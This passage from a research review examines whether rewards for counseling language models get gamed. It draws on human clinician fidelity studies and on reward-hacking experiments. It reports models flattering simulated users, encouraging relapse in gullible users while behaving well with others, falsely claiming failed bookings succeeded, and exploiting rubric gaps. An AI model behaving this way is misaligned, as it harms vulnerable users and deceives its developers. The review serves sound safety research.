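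## Human clinicians whose sessions are scored

Counselors were scored on fidelity long before language models were. Trainers code counselors' practice tapes, and researchers in clinical trials check that counselors deliver the assigned treatment. If scoring leads counselors to game the measure, decades of research on clinician training might contain evidence of it.

There is little direct evidence that clinicians change their behavior to score well rather than to counsel better, and the training trials didn't look for it. The trials did find that scores can diverge from practice. A clinician's score on a code can improve while clients talk as they did before, and a clinician can perform well with an actor but worse with a real client. Gaming could cause this, but so could shallow learning or a more difficult client.

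The clinicians in these studies also had a weaker incentive to score well than a training reward gives a model. They received feedback, coaching or nothing for their scores, and none of the trials paid them more for scoring higher.

### Training trials

*A small study of training in motivational interviewing* (Miller and Mount, 2001) followed 22 counselors for up to four months after a workshop. The counselors worked with offenders on probation, and 15 completed the study. The number of responses consistent with motivational interviewing rose by 47%, and the ratio of reflections to questions rose by 76%. However, the counselors confronted and warned clients about as often as before and still dominated the conversation. They reported large gains in skill, but their clients produced no more change talk and no less resistance.

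A developer who tracked the ratio of reflections to questions (R:Q) would have called this workshop a success. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and with 15 counselors it could have missed a modest change in client speech. Miller and his colleagues later wrote that the training had only added some reflective listening to the counselors' existing mix of approaches.

Miller, Yahne and colleagues then ran a larger trial, *A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing*, which randomly assigned 140 addiction professionals to five groups. Four groups attended a two-day workshop. Afterward, one received nothing further at first, one received written feedback on its tapes, one received up to six half-hour coaching calls, and one received both feedback and coaching. The fifth group waited and studied a manual and videos on its own.

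The feedback reports compared each clinician's MISC scores with those of experts. Coaches and clinicians discussed the clinicians' difficulties with real clients and rehearsed responses in role-plays. The table shows the average scores from sessions with real clients four months after training.

| Training | MI spirit (1–7) | R:Q | %CR | MI-consistent share | Client speech better than before training |
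|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-study only | 4.1 | 0.86 | 49% | 88% | No |
| Workshop | 4.1 | 1.14 | 50% | 90% | No |
| Workshop and feedback | 5.1 | 1.99 | 53% | 98% | No |
| Workshop and coaching | 5.0 | 2.03 | 54% | 96% | No |
| Workshop, feedback and coaching | 5.4 | 1.74 | 62% | 99% | Yes |

("No" means that the change was not statistically significant.)

Feedback alone and coaching alone each produced a reflection-to-question ratio of about 2. The group that had both had a lower ratio, but it was the only one in which client speech improved significantly. This counts against using the ratio to pick the best training, but not against the codes in general, because the same group had the highest spirit rating, percentage of complex reflections and MI-consistent share.

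The finding about client speech is fragile because it rests on 18 tapes, and because a significant change in one group but not in the others doesn't prove that the groups differed. A test of all six counselor measures together found no reliable difference among the four workshop groups. The trial also didn't track the clients' drinking or drug use.

These clinicians improved differently from the probation counselors. They already followed MI in most of what they said, and they raised their MI-consistent share mainly by dropping confrontations and other inconsistent behavior. In a commentary on the trial, Drug and Alcohol Findings (2013), a British review of addiction research, says that these habits seemed to return quickly without coaching. In the workshop-only group, the MI-consistent share rose from 83% before training to 94% the day after, then fell to 90% at four months, so some of the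 gain remained. The commentary suggests that trainees needed someone to help them notice how their clients were responding.

Extreme tapes can distort an average ratio of reflections to questions (R:Q) here too, as they probably did in the Dutch and Stockholm sessions. At the trial's last assessment, about eight months after the self-study group's delayed workshop, 13 clinicians from that group had an average R:Q of 3.22 with a standard deviation of 6.59. If a single tape caused this large spread, it had about 25 reflections per question and the other 12 averaged about 1.4. Nothing suggests that the clinician on that tape was trying to raise the ratio.

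### Feedback on scores and what it teaches

A clinician who has learned the skill behind a code should be able to tell roughly when they have used it. Beckman, Lindqvist and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Correspondence between practitioners' self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings* with 134 employees of Swedish institutions for young people with psychosocial problems and adults with addictions. Half were assigned to ordinary group supervision. The others had six phone sessions, one a month, with a supervisor who went through their MITI scores.

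After each recording, the employees judged their own session. For the reflection-to-question ratio (R:Q), they said only whether they had made more reflections than questions, about as many, or fewer. Six months into the study, the correlation between these answers and the measured ratios was 0.00 for employees who received MITI feedback and 0.37 for those who did not. By 12 months, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.70, respectively.

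That doesn't establish that the feedback made people worse judges of themselves, because the two groups did not differ reliably in how their accuracy changed, and 40% of the participants dropped out. But detailed feedback on the codes evidently did not teach people to recognize them in their own speech. The phone sessions never included a comparison of the scores with the employees' own impressions of their session, which might have helped.

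Some of the employees received feedback only on the behavior counts, and others received feedback on the global ratings as well. Comparing the two groups would come close to testing for Goodhart effects in people, since feedback on counts alone might raise the counts without a matching rise in Empathy. Beckman and colleagues analyze them as one group.

Clinicians can reach a count-based threshold without earning comparably high ratings. In *Fidelity of a Motivational Interviewing Intervention for Improving Return to Work*, social insurance caseworkers had six days of motivational interviewing (MI) training and continuing supervision. Their 21 recorded sessions averaged a reflection-to-question ratio of 1.1, just above the "fair" threshold, but their relational score of 3.2 and their 34% share of complex reflections were below the "fair" thresholds for those measures. In *Is the process of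 delivery of an individually tailored lifestyle intervention*, one health coach averaged a reflection-to-question ratio of 1.09 but an MI spirit rating of 2.7 out of 5, and none of the sampled sessions met MI guidelines.

Practice aimed at difficult moments may work better than practice aimed at total scores. Norouzian (2023), in *Learning to Manage Resistance and Ambivalence*, analyzed a trial in which 88 therapists attended either a traditional MI workshop or one built on deliberate practice (repeated, effortful practice with expert feedback). Four months later, each therapist interviewed people ambivalent about a change. Observers coded how much the interviewees resisted and how well the therapist responded to their ambivalence.

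After the traditional workshop, therapists who had started out better at responding to resistance met less of it and made fewer errors, whereas after deliberate practice, therapists did well regardless of where they had started. The type of workshop made no such difference to how often therapists responded appropriately. These measures depend on what the interviewee has just said, so a stock phrase would improve a therapist's score on them less than it would on a count of reflections.

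### Chosen tapes, actors and real clients

Miller and colleagues asked clinicians to send in a session that reflected their best performance, and they regard the scores as a best case. A clinician can raise a score by choosing which session to send, without changing their practice. If a clinician records ten sessions and the scores are normally distributed, the best of the ten will, on average, score 1.54 standard deviations above that clinician's mean.

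The clinician can gain that much only by knowing which session would score highest. If their judgment correlates with the score at only 0.2, the expected gain drops to 0.2 × 1.54, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Beckman and colleagues' correlations suggest that clinicians choose badly, although they compare different people rather than one person's sessions. Martino, Ball and colleagues (2009), in *Correspondence of motivational enhancement treatment integrity ratings among therapists, supervisors, and observers*, found that therapists and their supervisors both rated fidelity more generously than independent observers did. Selecting recordings at random prevents clinicians from choosing their best sessions, as long as they record every session.

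Using actors makes sessions easier to compare, but a clinician's performance with an actor poorly predicts their performance with clients. In Miller and colleagues' trial, clinicians' ratio of reflections to questions (R:Q) with an actor the day after training correlated at only 0.26 with their R:Q with a real client four months later. None of the other five measures had a higher correlation. Forgetting, later coaching, and the noise in a 20-minute sample explain some of this weak correlation.

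Decker, Carroll and colleagues (2012), in *Correspondence of Motivational Interviewing Adherence and Competence Ratings*, compared 91 clinicians' scores in role-plays and real sessions. Bard (2023), in *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in ‘simulated’ and ‘real-life’ consultations differ*, reports that the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.27. Another analysis, of 826 sessions by 189 therapists, found an average correlation of 0.4. Therapists' scores also varied much less between actors than between patients, so a test with actors misses much of the variation in ordinary practice.

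Bard's own study compared 36 Swedish cattle vets in phone role-plays and on real farm visits. Half had received MI training.

| Measure | With an actor | With a real client |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivating Change Talk (1–5) | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Partnership (1–5) | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Questions | 9.8 | 15.5 |
| Reflections | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| Seeking Collaboration | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Persuade with Permission | 3.4 | 1.0 |

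The vets asked permission and sought collaboration far more often with actors than with real clients, and stock phrases can earn both of these codes. The ratio of reflections to questions (R:Q) would not have shown this difference between the two settings. The average number of reflections divided by the average number of questions was 0.58 with actors and slightly higher, 0.66, with real clients, whose sessions had less partnership and empathy.

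One explanation Bard considers is that an actor reminds clinicians that someone is assessing them. Studies have found that doctors exaggerated their empathy in simulated consultations and that police officers spelled out their conduct more elaborately than usual in role-played interviews. These findings come closest to direct evidence that people perform for an assessor. But the farm visits also differed in that they took place in person, often covered several problems at once, and involved clients the vets already knew. The vets were recorded in both settings and could choose which clients to visit, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of being watched.

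The role-plays were still somewhat informative. Whether skill was scored with actors or with clients, vets in the highest skill group heard about 1.5 times as much change talk on real farms as untrained vets did. Five of the 18 trained vets fell into different skill groups in the two settings. The other 18 vets were untrained and formed a group of their own, so they couldn't change groups. The balance between change talk and sustain talk didn't differ between the groups.

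### Following the manual at the relationship's expense

The Vanderbilt II study, which Henry, Strupp and colleagues published in 1993, is the best-known warning about training therapists to follow a manual. Sixteen therapists treated patients before and after a year of training in time-limited dynamic psychotherapy, a short treatment that works on recurring patterns in a patient's relationships. After the training they followed the manual more closely, but they were also less supportive of patients and more defensive.

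The study had no comparison group of untrained therapists, so other changes over the year could have contributed. Therapists who have just learned a method may also be stiff for a while. Training included supervision and a new theory of treatment as well as a manual, so the result doesn't show that measuring adherence damaged the therapeutic relationship. It does show that adherence rose while the relationship worsened in the same therapists, which a correlation across therapists can't show.

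Good therapists may also depart from a method on purpose. In *Treatment adherence*, raters scored adherence at several points in the psychodynamic therapy of 70 clients. Clients had better outcomes when their therapist's adherence varied more over the treatment, and this variation accounted for about 10% of the differences in outcome. The therapists may have adapted to what each client needed, or clients who were improving may have given them more freedom to vary. If the first explanation is right, a reward for high adherence in every session would train out this useful adaptation.

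A counselor can also elicit the speech a theory calls for without having a real relationship with the patient. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* describes two patients with schizophrenia whose change talk was too poor or too artificial to count as a possible active ingredient. One patient avoided serious conversation, and in the other case no trust developed. One therapist asked, "You're sleeping well, aren't you, on these medications?" A patient who answers yes has said something in favor of the medication, but the therapist supplied the reason. Neither therapist was working for a reward, but a policy rewarded for change talk could easily learn to ask such questions.

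### Software that scores trainees

Software can give clinicians many more scores than human coders can. Hirsch and colleagues (2018), in *It's Hard to Argue with a Computer*, showed 21 counselors and trainees a system that rates MI sessions automatically. Participants worried about surveillance and about managers misusing the scores, and they questioned whether a computer's judgment is objective. Surveillance and misuse might lead people to game their scores, but the study didn't follow anyone working under a scoring system.

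Practitioners may also prefer measures that are easier to game. In focus groups reported in *Monitoring Fidelity to an Evidence-Based Treatment*, 22 practitioners who had introduced MI in child and youth mental health services stressed the value of a brief, straightforward tool for checking fidelity. A short checklist is more likely to be used, but it leaves out more of what a counselor does.

Automated feedback changes what trainees say. Tanana and colleagues (2019), in *Development and Evaluation of ClientBot*, randomly assigned 151 non-therapists to practice with a simulated client, with either immediate feedback on open questions and reflections or only an introduction to these skills. The feedback group made 91% more reflections during practice and 76% more after the feedback stopped. They also asked more open questions, but only while the feedback lasted.

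Louie and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, ran a similar trial with 94 novice counselors. Those who practiced with a simulated patient and received feedback modestly improved their use of reflections and questions. Those who practiced without feedback did not improve, and their empathy declined. When asked what they had learned, the feedback group talked more about listening and validating feelings, while the others still focused on solutions.

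The trainees' lasting use of reflections and their own accounts suggest that they learned more than how to score well with the software. But both trials used simulated clients and tested skills that the feedback had covered, so a trainee who had learned only to produce sentences that sound like reflections could also have done well. Ruling this out would require tests with real clients and raters who check whether the reflections are accurate.

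### Scored empathy in medical schools

Medical schools grade students' empathy in examinations with actors who play patients. Wear and Varley (2008) argue in *Rituals of Verification* that these examinations can turn empathy into a performance. On their view, students learn which phrases and gestures the examiner expects, and the school takes the resulting scores as proof that it has trained caring doctors, even though the students' concern for patients may not have changed.

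A defender of the examinations can reply that patients experience a doctor's behavior, not the doctor's feelings. A student who has practiced pausing and asking about a patient's fears may do so on a busy ward, whatever they feel, and the feeling might even develop after the practice. A school also needs a way to stop students who are dismissive toward patients, and an examination can provide that minimum check.

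Bard's study of vets gives each side some support. The vets were rated higher with actors, as one would expect if they were performing, but those who did best with actors also heard more change talk from real farmers. A medical school could test whether the same is true of its students' empathy by comparing their examination scores with ratings from patients who don't know those scores.

### How far the comparison with models goes

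Clinicians in Miller and colleagues' trial submitted at most five sessions for scoring in about a year, and feedback on later tapes usually took four to six weeks. The policy that Baldo and colleagues trained received scores for about 102,000 replies. A clinician has little chance of discovering from five tapes that a certain opening scores well, but training will push a policy toward that opening if the policy tries it a few hundred times.

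Clinicians also have to guess which of their session tapes will score well, and this limits how strongly they can select for the score. When a policy is trained with reinforcement learning, the scores directly determine which of 16 replies become more likely, so guesswork doesn't limit the selection.

Clinicians have reasons to resist a bad incentive because most want their clients to get better, and they can see a client's disappointment when a reflection is inaccurate. In their workshops, Miller and colleagues taught trainees to treat a client's change talk as a sign that they were on track and resistance as a signal to try something else. A policy rewarded for single replies gets no feedback on how the client would have reacted. It also has no professional aims to counter the reward, except any that remain from its earlier training.

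Some problems with human clinicians don't apply to models. Clinicians get tired, change jobs and lose skills when coaching ends. A model doesn't change once its training stops, but that means it also keeps any bad habits it learned in training.

Miller and colleagues gave trainees the full range of their scores but never told them which six measures would decide the trial's results, so trainees couldn't concentrate on those six. A policy, however, can learn to exploit any measure in its reward without this information. Keeping a measure secret from a policy helps only if the developer leaves it out of the reward and uses it to check the result, as Baldo and colleagues did with MindEval.

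In Miller and Mount's study, counselors used more reflections, but their clients spoke as before. A developer who raises a model's scores therefore still has to check whether clients speak differently. The lesson applies to models with little change because it doesn't depend on why the counselors' scores rose. The difference between actors and real clients also matters, since most trained models have only talked with simulated clients. Conversations sampled at random from actual use would be a better test than prepared profiles, provided the clients have agreed to it.

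The lack of documented gaming among clinicians is weak evidence that models won't game the codes. Clinicians in the trials had few attempts, slow feedback and not much to gain, so they had little opportunity to find the codes' weaknesses.

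## Experiments that change the reward: does gaming shrink or move?

A developer who expects a policy to game process codes can change the reward, for example by scoring how the client feels instead of what the counselor says. But any new reward may only replace one kind of gaming with another.

### The relocation argument

Applied to process codes, the skeptic's argument has four steps:

1. A policy can game outcome measures. If clients rate the conversation, it can flatter them.
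2. Process codes are proxies too, because they record what the counselor said and not whether the client benefited.
3. Optimization exploits whatever separates a proxy from its target.
4. Rewarding process instead of outcomes therefore changes the form of the gaming but doesn't end it.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third is too strong. Training can reinforce only behavior that the policy already sometimes produces. A trick with a one-in-a-million chance per reply would probably never have come up among the 102,000 replies in the experiment with psychologists' preferences. Training can also stop before the policy learns a trick, which may have happened with DynaOpt and MIThinker, whose scores rose by only a few percent. A more defensible claim is that a policy will probably find the easy exploits if training goes on long enough.

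Even if that version is true, process rewards could still be much better than outcome rewards. Models might game both, but the gaming might be less frequent, easier to detect or less harmful to clients under process rewards.

### Rewarding how a simulated user feels

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using the emotions of simulated users as the reward. DeepSeek-V3, a larger language model, played a person with a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, it reasoned about how that person would feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward for the conversation was the final score divided by 100.

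The researchers call this reward verifiable because the score follows from explicit reasoning steps. In mathematics, a reward is verifiable when a program can check an answer against the correct one. An emotion score is a model's account of how an invented person would react, so there is no correct answer to check it against.

On a benchmark with the same kind of simulated user, the best version's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of failed conversations fell from 76% to 9%. But DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the policy may partly have learned what DeepSeek-V3 in particular responds well to. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later tested the released RLVER model on EQ-Bench3, a different test of emotional intelligence. It scored 61.8 out of 100, compared with 60.1 for the untrained model. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and *PERM*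 was presenting a rival method. Still, the much smaller gain on EQ-Bench3 suggests that much of the improvement is specific to the simulator.

Wang, Ma and colleagues claim that their policy learned empathy rather than just writing longer replies. They tracked reply length on 30 test conversations during training. In one pair of runs, the model that reasoned before replying wrote shorter replies at first than the one that didn't, and its replies grew longer only after its emotion scores were high. In the other pair, the reasoning model's replies were shorter for most of the training. This is fair evidence that length was not the main shortcut, though 30 conversations are few and the late growth in length deserves a closer look.

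Flattery is still a possible explanation after length is ruled out. The policy used praise markedly more often, and in the best run its use of what the researchers call deep empathy rose more than eightfold. That category includes restating the client's problem, agreeing with the client's view and sharing a personal story, which a language model would have to invent. The researchers judged each strategy by how much it raised the simulated user's emotion score. If that user is easy to flatter, this measure can't distinguish flattery from skill.

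Simulated users may be easy to please. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first response to the model, whereas human users became only slightly more sycophantic over the conversation. RLVER's reward also leaves out anything the user does after the conversation.

### Training on user approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users, the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. In one setting, therapy-talk, users tell a chatbot therapist that they badly want to do something harmful, such as using drugs again. Some of these users approve of replies that encourage them. The model had already had safety training and at first gave sensible advice, but within a few rounds of training on user approval it encouraged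 the harmful behavior.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win these users' approval. Their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage them and to behave properly with the other 98%. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training.

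Such targeting is hard to find by reading transcripts. If 2% of users are gameable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none of them, and needs to read about 150 to bring that chance below 5%. By contrast, the "Okay" that opened about 60% of replies in the psychologist-preference experiment would appear in 99% of random samples of five replies. Asking the policy for its reasoning doesn't help much. When Williams and colleagues gave the trained model a private space to reason, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

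Two attempts to repair the training had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, barely reduced the harm in therapy-talk. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in a flight-booking task with an outcome reward, it replaced one form of gaming with another. The policy trained without the filter falsely told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Filtering stopped this, but the policy began persuading users not to book, which is harder to recognize as a fault.

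The study used only simulated users, who were instructed to approve of harmful replies. It therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines a related case in which language models compete for audiences.

A process reward gives a policy less incentive to single out vulnerable clients. Williams and colleagues point out that a policy usually has no information about a paid annotator, so it can't tailor its replies to that person's weaknesses. The same applies to an automated MITI coder that uses one set of rules for every conversation. A policy could still gain from treating some clients differently, for instance by guessing at the feelings of those who never correct it. But if the coder works as intended, agreeing that a client should go back to drugs would lower the Softening Sustain Talk rating, even if the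 client were pleased. A reward that only counts reflections would not penalize that agreement.

### Combining several views of empathy

A developer can also score both sides of the conversation. PERM trains a policy on single replies to people who describe an emotional situation, and GPT-4o-mini gives each reply three scores between 0 and 1. Resonation measures whether the policy's private analysis identifies the person's feelings and needs. Expression measures whether the reply conveys that understanding, and reception measures how the person would probably receive it. The empathy reward is the harmonic mean of the three:

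r_emp = 3 / (1/r_res + 1/r_exp + 1/r_rec)

Suppose a warm but mistaken reply scores 0.2 for resonation and 1 on the other two scales, while a plainer reply scores 0.6 on all three. An ordinary average gives the warm reply 0.73 and the plain one 0.6, so training would favor warmth without understanding. The harmonic mean gives the warm reply 3 / (5 + 1 + 1), or 0.43, and the plain one still 0.6. It also rewards the policy more for improving the low score, since raising resonation from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.24 to the harmonic mean and 0.07 to the ordinary average.

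A fourth score, from the point of view of a bystander, covers clarity, accuracy, repetition and flattery. It can only lower the reward:

reward = r_emp + 0.5 × (r_bys − 1)

A long, gushing reply with an empathy reward of 0.8 and a bystander score of 0.4 therefore ends up with 0.5.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested what each part contributes by training without it. The table shows some of their EQ-Bench3 results. The overall score is out of 100 and the others are out of 20. Pragmatic emotional intelligence is the practical side of handling a social situation.

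| Training | Warmth | Pragmatic emotional intelligence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 11.4 | 60.1 |
| PERM | 12.7 | 13.4 | 66.6 |
| PERM without the bystander score | 13.1 | 12.5 | 64.9 |

Without the bystander score, the policy became warmer but less useful. The researchers attribute this to the policy showing excessive empathy to raise its score from the judge. The differences are modest and come from a language-model judge, but they fit the pattern expected from gaming. Adding the bystander score reduced the problem, and warmth still stayed well above its starting level.

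A study with 68 participants gives PERM some human support. Participants preferred its replies to those of a model trained on a general reward model in 72% of EQ-Bench3 comparisons of overall emotional intelligence, but the two models tied for empathy on everyday emotional situations. Participants did not compare PERM with the version that lacked the bystander score, so the evidence for the bystander score comes only from the judge.

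The harmonic mean penalizes replies that neglect one dimension, but it doesn't protect against an error that affects all of them. GPT-4o-mini supplies every score in PERM. If a phrase such as "your feelings make complete sense" leads it to raise all three empathy scores from 0.4 to 0.8, the harmonic mean doubles, just as the average does. PERM also scores one reply at a time, so it can't penalize a phrase for appearing in every reply, and neither can the reward based on psychologists' preferences.

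The text a scorer reads matters as much as how its scores are combined. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot partly on a reward model that judges whether a person or a language model wrote a reply. When they trained that reward model on isolated replies, it learned surface style, and the chatbot produced replies that sounded human but didn't fit the conversation. The researchers call this a typical form of reward hacking.

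To fix this, they added the conversation to the training data. In some examples, they replaced a human's last reply with a model's. In others, they swapped the last user message between two conversations and left the replies in place, so that a natural-sounding reply no longer fit. Min and colleagues had used nearly the same method to stop PAIR from rewarding reflections that ignored the client. In both cases, a developer can close the gap by letting the scorer read the client's words.

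A reward that takes the client's words into account can be gamed in a new way. *Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded answers to long Chinese posts about personal problems. Its reward model turns the post and the answer into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the answer earns a point if the two are similar enough. The reward model was trained with generic sentences and answers with the wrong emotion as bad examples, but not copies of the post, so an answer that mostly repeats the post might pass. The threshold limits the damage, as a capped R:Q reward would, because extra similarity earns nothing more.

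### Better scorers and the gaps in a rubric

Some of the best measurements of gaming come from medicine and science, where developers often train models on rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good answer. A language model, called the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. MITI codes also break a broad judgment into smaller ones, but a rubric of this type is usually written for one question.

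In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two sources of gaming that the relocation argument treats as one. The verifier can misapply the rubric, or the rubric can omit something important.

To measure the first, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak verifier, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on 76% to 82% of criteria, or a strong one, which agreed on 92%. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the policy had just started to get credit for were rejected by all three panel models.

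| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, the policy was mostly learning how to get undeserved credit. The strong verifier didn't eliminate undeserved credit, but it kept the rate much lower and prevented it from growing. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

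The errors fell into similar categories with both verifiers. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In another 35%, the answer got credit for something it never stated, and in the rest, it matched the topic but not the specific claim. A MITI coder could make the first kind of error by rating Partnership highly when a counselor asks permission but doesn't wait for the client's reply.

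The second source of gaming remained even with the strong verifier. In the medical run, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 86% of questions. When the same judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but relevance fell by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

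Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded the absence of a fault. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong. The evidence is correlational, since they didn't train on a rubric with a different balance. But a reward made of MITI counts would have the same imbalance. It would give credit for each reflection, affirmation and autonomy statement, and no code would penalize a reply for being too long or missing the point.

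In these experiments, gaming both shrank and moved. The strong verifier cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining loss had more to do with the rubric than with the verifier's mistakes. Similarly, a developer who replaced a poor MITI classifier with an excellent one could expect less undeserved credit for reflections but no protection against habits that the MITI doesn't measure.

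*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step to make the rubric harder to exploit. It scores all replies to the same question on the same reduced rubric, so the comparison between them stays fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways still scores well.

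GPT-4o-mini provided the training scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the policy's answers on separate medical and science benchmarks every 20 steps. The table shows Claude's scores, as percentages, for the largest policy (8 billion parameters).

| Criteria ignored | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
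| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The best scores differ little, so dropout mainly slows the decline that follows, without preventing it. In science, the policy with 50% dropout still lost 16 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer who knew when to stop training would gain much less from the method. Ignoring 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than using all of them. Each setting had only one run.

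Dropout is harder to use with the MITI for two reasons. The method always keeps at least three criteria, so if the reward were built from the four summary scores with thresholds, only one could be dropped at a time. Some scores also overlap, since complex reflections raise both R:Q and %CR. If a developer dropped each score independently half of the time, both would be absent on only a quarter of steps. Yang, Guo and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together.

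Both teams relied on expensive judges to see the decline, but Mahmoud and colleagues also found a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the same answers would be without the rubric. This gap shrinks while the policy is learning the rubric's criteria. In training with the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, although the training reward kept rising. A developer could try the same test with the MITI manual in the prompt.

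Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately add known biases to the judge to detect when a policy begins to exploit them. The counseling equivalent would be a coder deliberately set to credit every "It sounds like". *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. The penalties that Baldo and colleagues added during training act after a habit has appeared. Their retrained reward model shows that a repair can also introduce new faults.

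### Clinical rewards that held up under human raters

Two experiments count against the strong form of the relocation argument. *TherapyGym* (2026) rewarded a policy for following cognitive behavioral therapy and for avoiding unsafe replies in conversations with simulated patients. The language-model judge's rating of the policy's skill rose from 0.16 to 0.59, and human raters' scores rose almost as much, from 0.15 to 0.57. The rate of safety violations identified by humans fell from 0.38 to 0.20. If the policy had mainly exploited the judge's mistakes, the human scores should have risen much less than the judge's.

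However, the human raters used the same kind of skill rating as the judge. They could catch credit the policy hadn't earned, but their scores would not drop for faults the scale doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues found such faults only by removing the rubric.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports gains that held when psychiatrists played the patients and graded the transcripts. In tests designed to make the model underestimate how urgently a patient needed care, training more than halved those errors. The model still sometimes failed when patients hid an acute risk behind a harmless complaint. The simulator predicted the direction of the improvements in every clinical category but not their size, so it was more reliable for training the model than for estimating how much the model had improved.

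An intake interview is meant to uncover facts, such as whether a patient is suicidal, and a reward can be based on whether the model found them. MI is meant to help someone resolve mixed feelings, which involves fewer facts that can be checked this way, so these gains may not carry over.

### Simulated clients who hold back

A simulated client can also reward good counseling indirectly, by opening up only when the counseling is good. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a client, Evoke-Sim, for smoking cessation. They designed it to test counselors, but it would also be a natural source of rewards for training them.

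Each client follows one of 83 profiles drawn from real smokers' conversations with a chatbot. At first the simulator's prompt contains only the client's background. The client's motives for quitting, barriers and possible next steps stay hidden until the counselor asks about them at a suitable time, and at most one new item comes out per turn. The conversation has three stages:

| Stage | What the counselor must draw out | What ends the conversation early |
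|---|---|---|
| Ambivalence | At least one motive and one barrier | No success within 10 client turns, or repeated requests for next steps |
| Change talk | Enough change talk to outweigh sustain talk by a set margin in the last 10 turns | Too much sustain talk, or repeated requests for next steps |
| Commitment | A commitment to change after discussing next steps | Too much sustain talk |

These rules block several habits that a reward based on counts would allow. A counselor who asks for three or more kinds of information at once learns nothing new, so stacking questions doesn't help. A confrontation makes the client refuse to answer or talk about barriers. A counselor can't skip straight to a plan, as the therapists did in the drug trial that Miller and Rollnick describe, and can't avoid sustain talk altogether, because the first stage requires a barrier.

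But a policy could game this client too. Rules determine when the client moves on, but language models classify what the counselor is asking for, whether the counselor's behavior fits MI and whether the client's words are change talk. The policy only has to produce wording that those classifiers accept. It could learn a script that asks every client for one reason to quit, one reason not to, a few more reasons to quit and then a next step. It could also make two early requests for a plan without ending the conversation. In the second stage, it could raise the client's score with leading questions such as "You'd like to be around for your kids, wouldn't you?", because a classifier might count even a polite "I suppose so" as change talk.

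One of the counselors Zhu and colleagues test receives the simulator's internal signals about the conversation. That makes sense for a tool that compares counselors, but it also shows that a counselor can use the stages to guide its choices. A policy would not need direct access to them, since it would learn from its rewards over many conversations which sequences bring the client to the end.

Training with a strict simulated client may also produce a worse policy. Wang, Ma and colleagues tried a more reserved simulated user, who accepted 33% of the policy's strategies, compared with 52% for the easier user. Policies trained with the reserved user did worse even when tested on equally reserved users, scoring 44.7 compared with 59.6 for the best version trained with the easier user. With Evoke-Sim, a weak policy's conversations might all end in the first stage, and it would then learn nothing,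 as with a pass-fail reward that no conversation passes. A developer could give partial credit for each step, but the policy could learn to game each of those credits too.

More lifelike simulated clients may help. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) models how a client's psychological traits and symptoms affect one another, and 30 mental health professionals and trainees rated its clients the most authentic of those they tried. However, these ratings reflect how the clients behave with people who talk normally, which a policy in training may not do.

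### What remains exploitable, and who could notice

The three kinds of reward leave different openings, and different people are in a position to notice them.

| Reward | What it leaves exploitable | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
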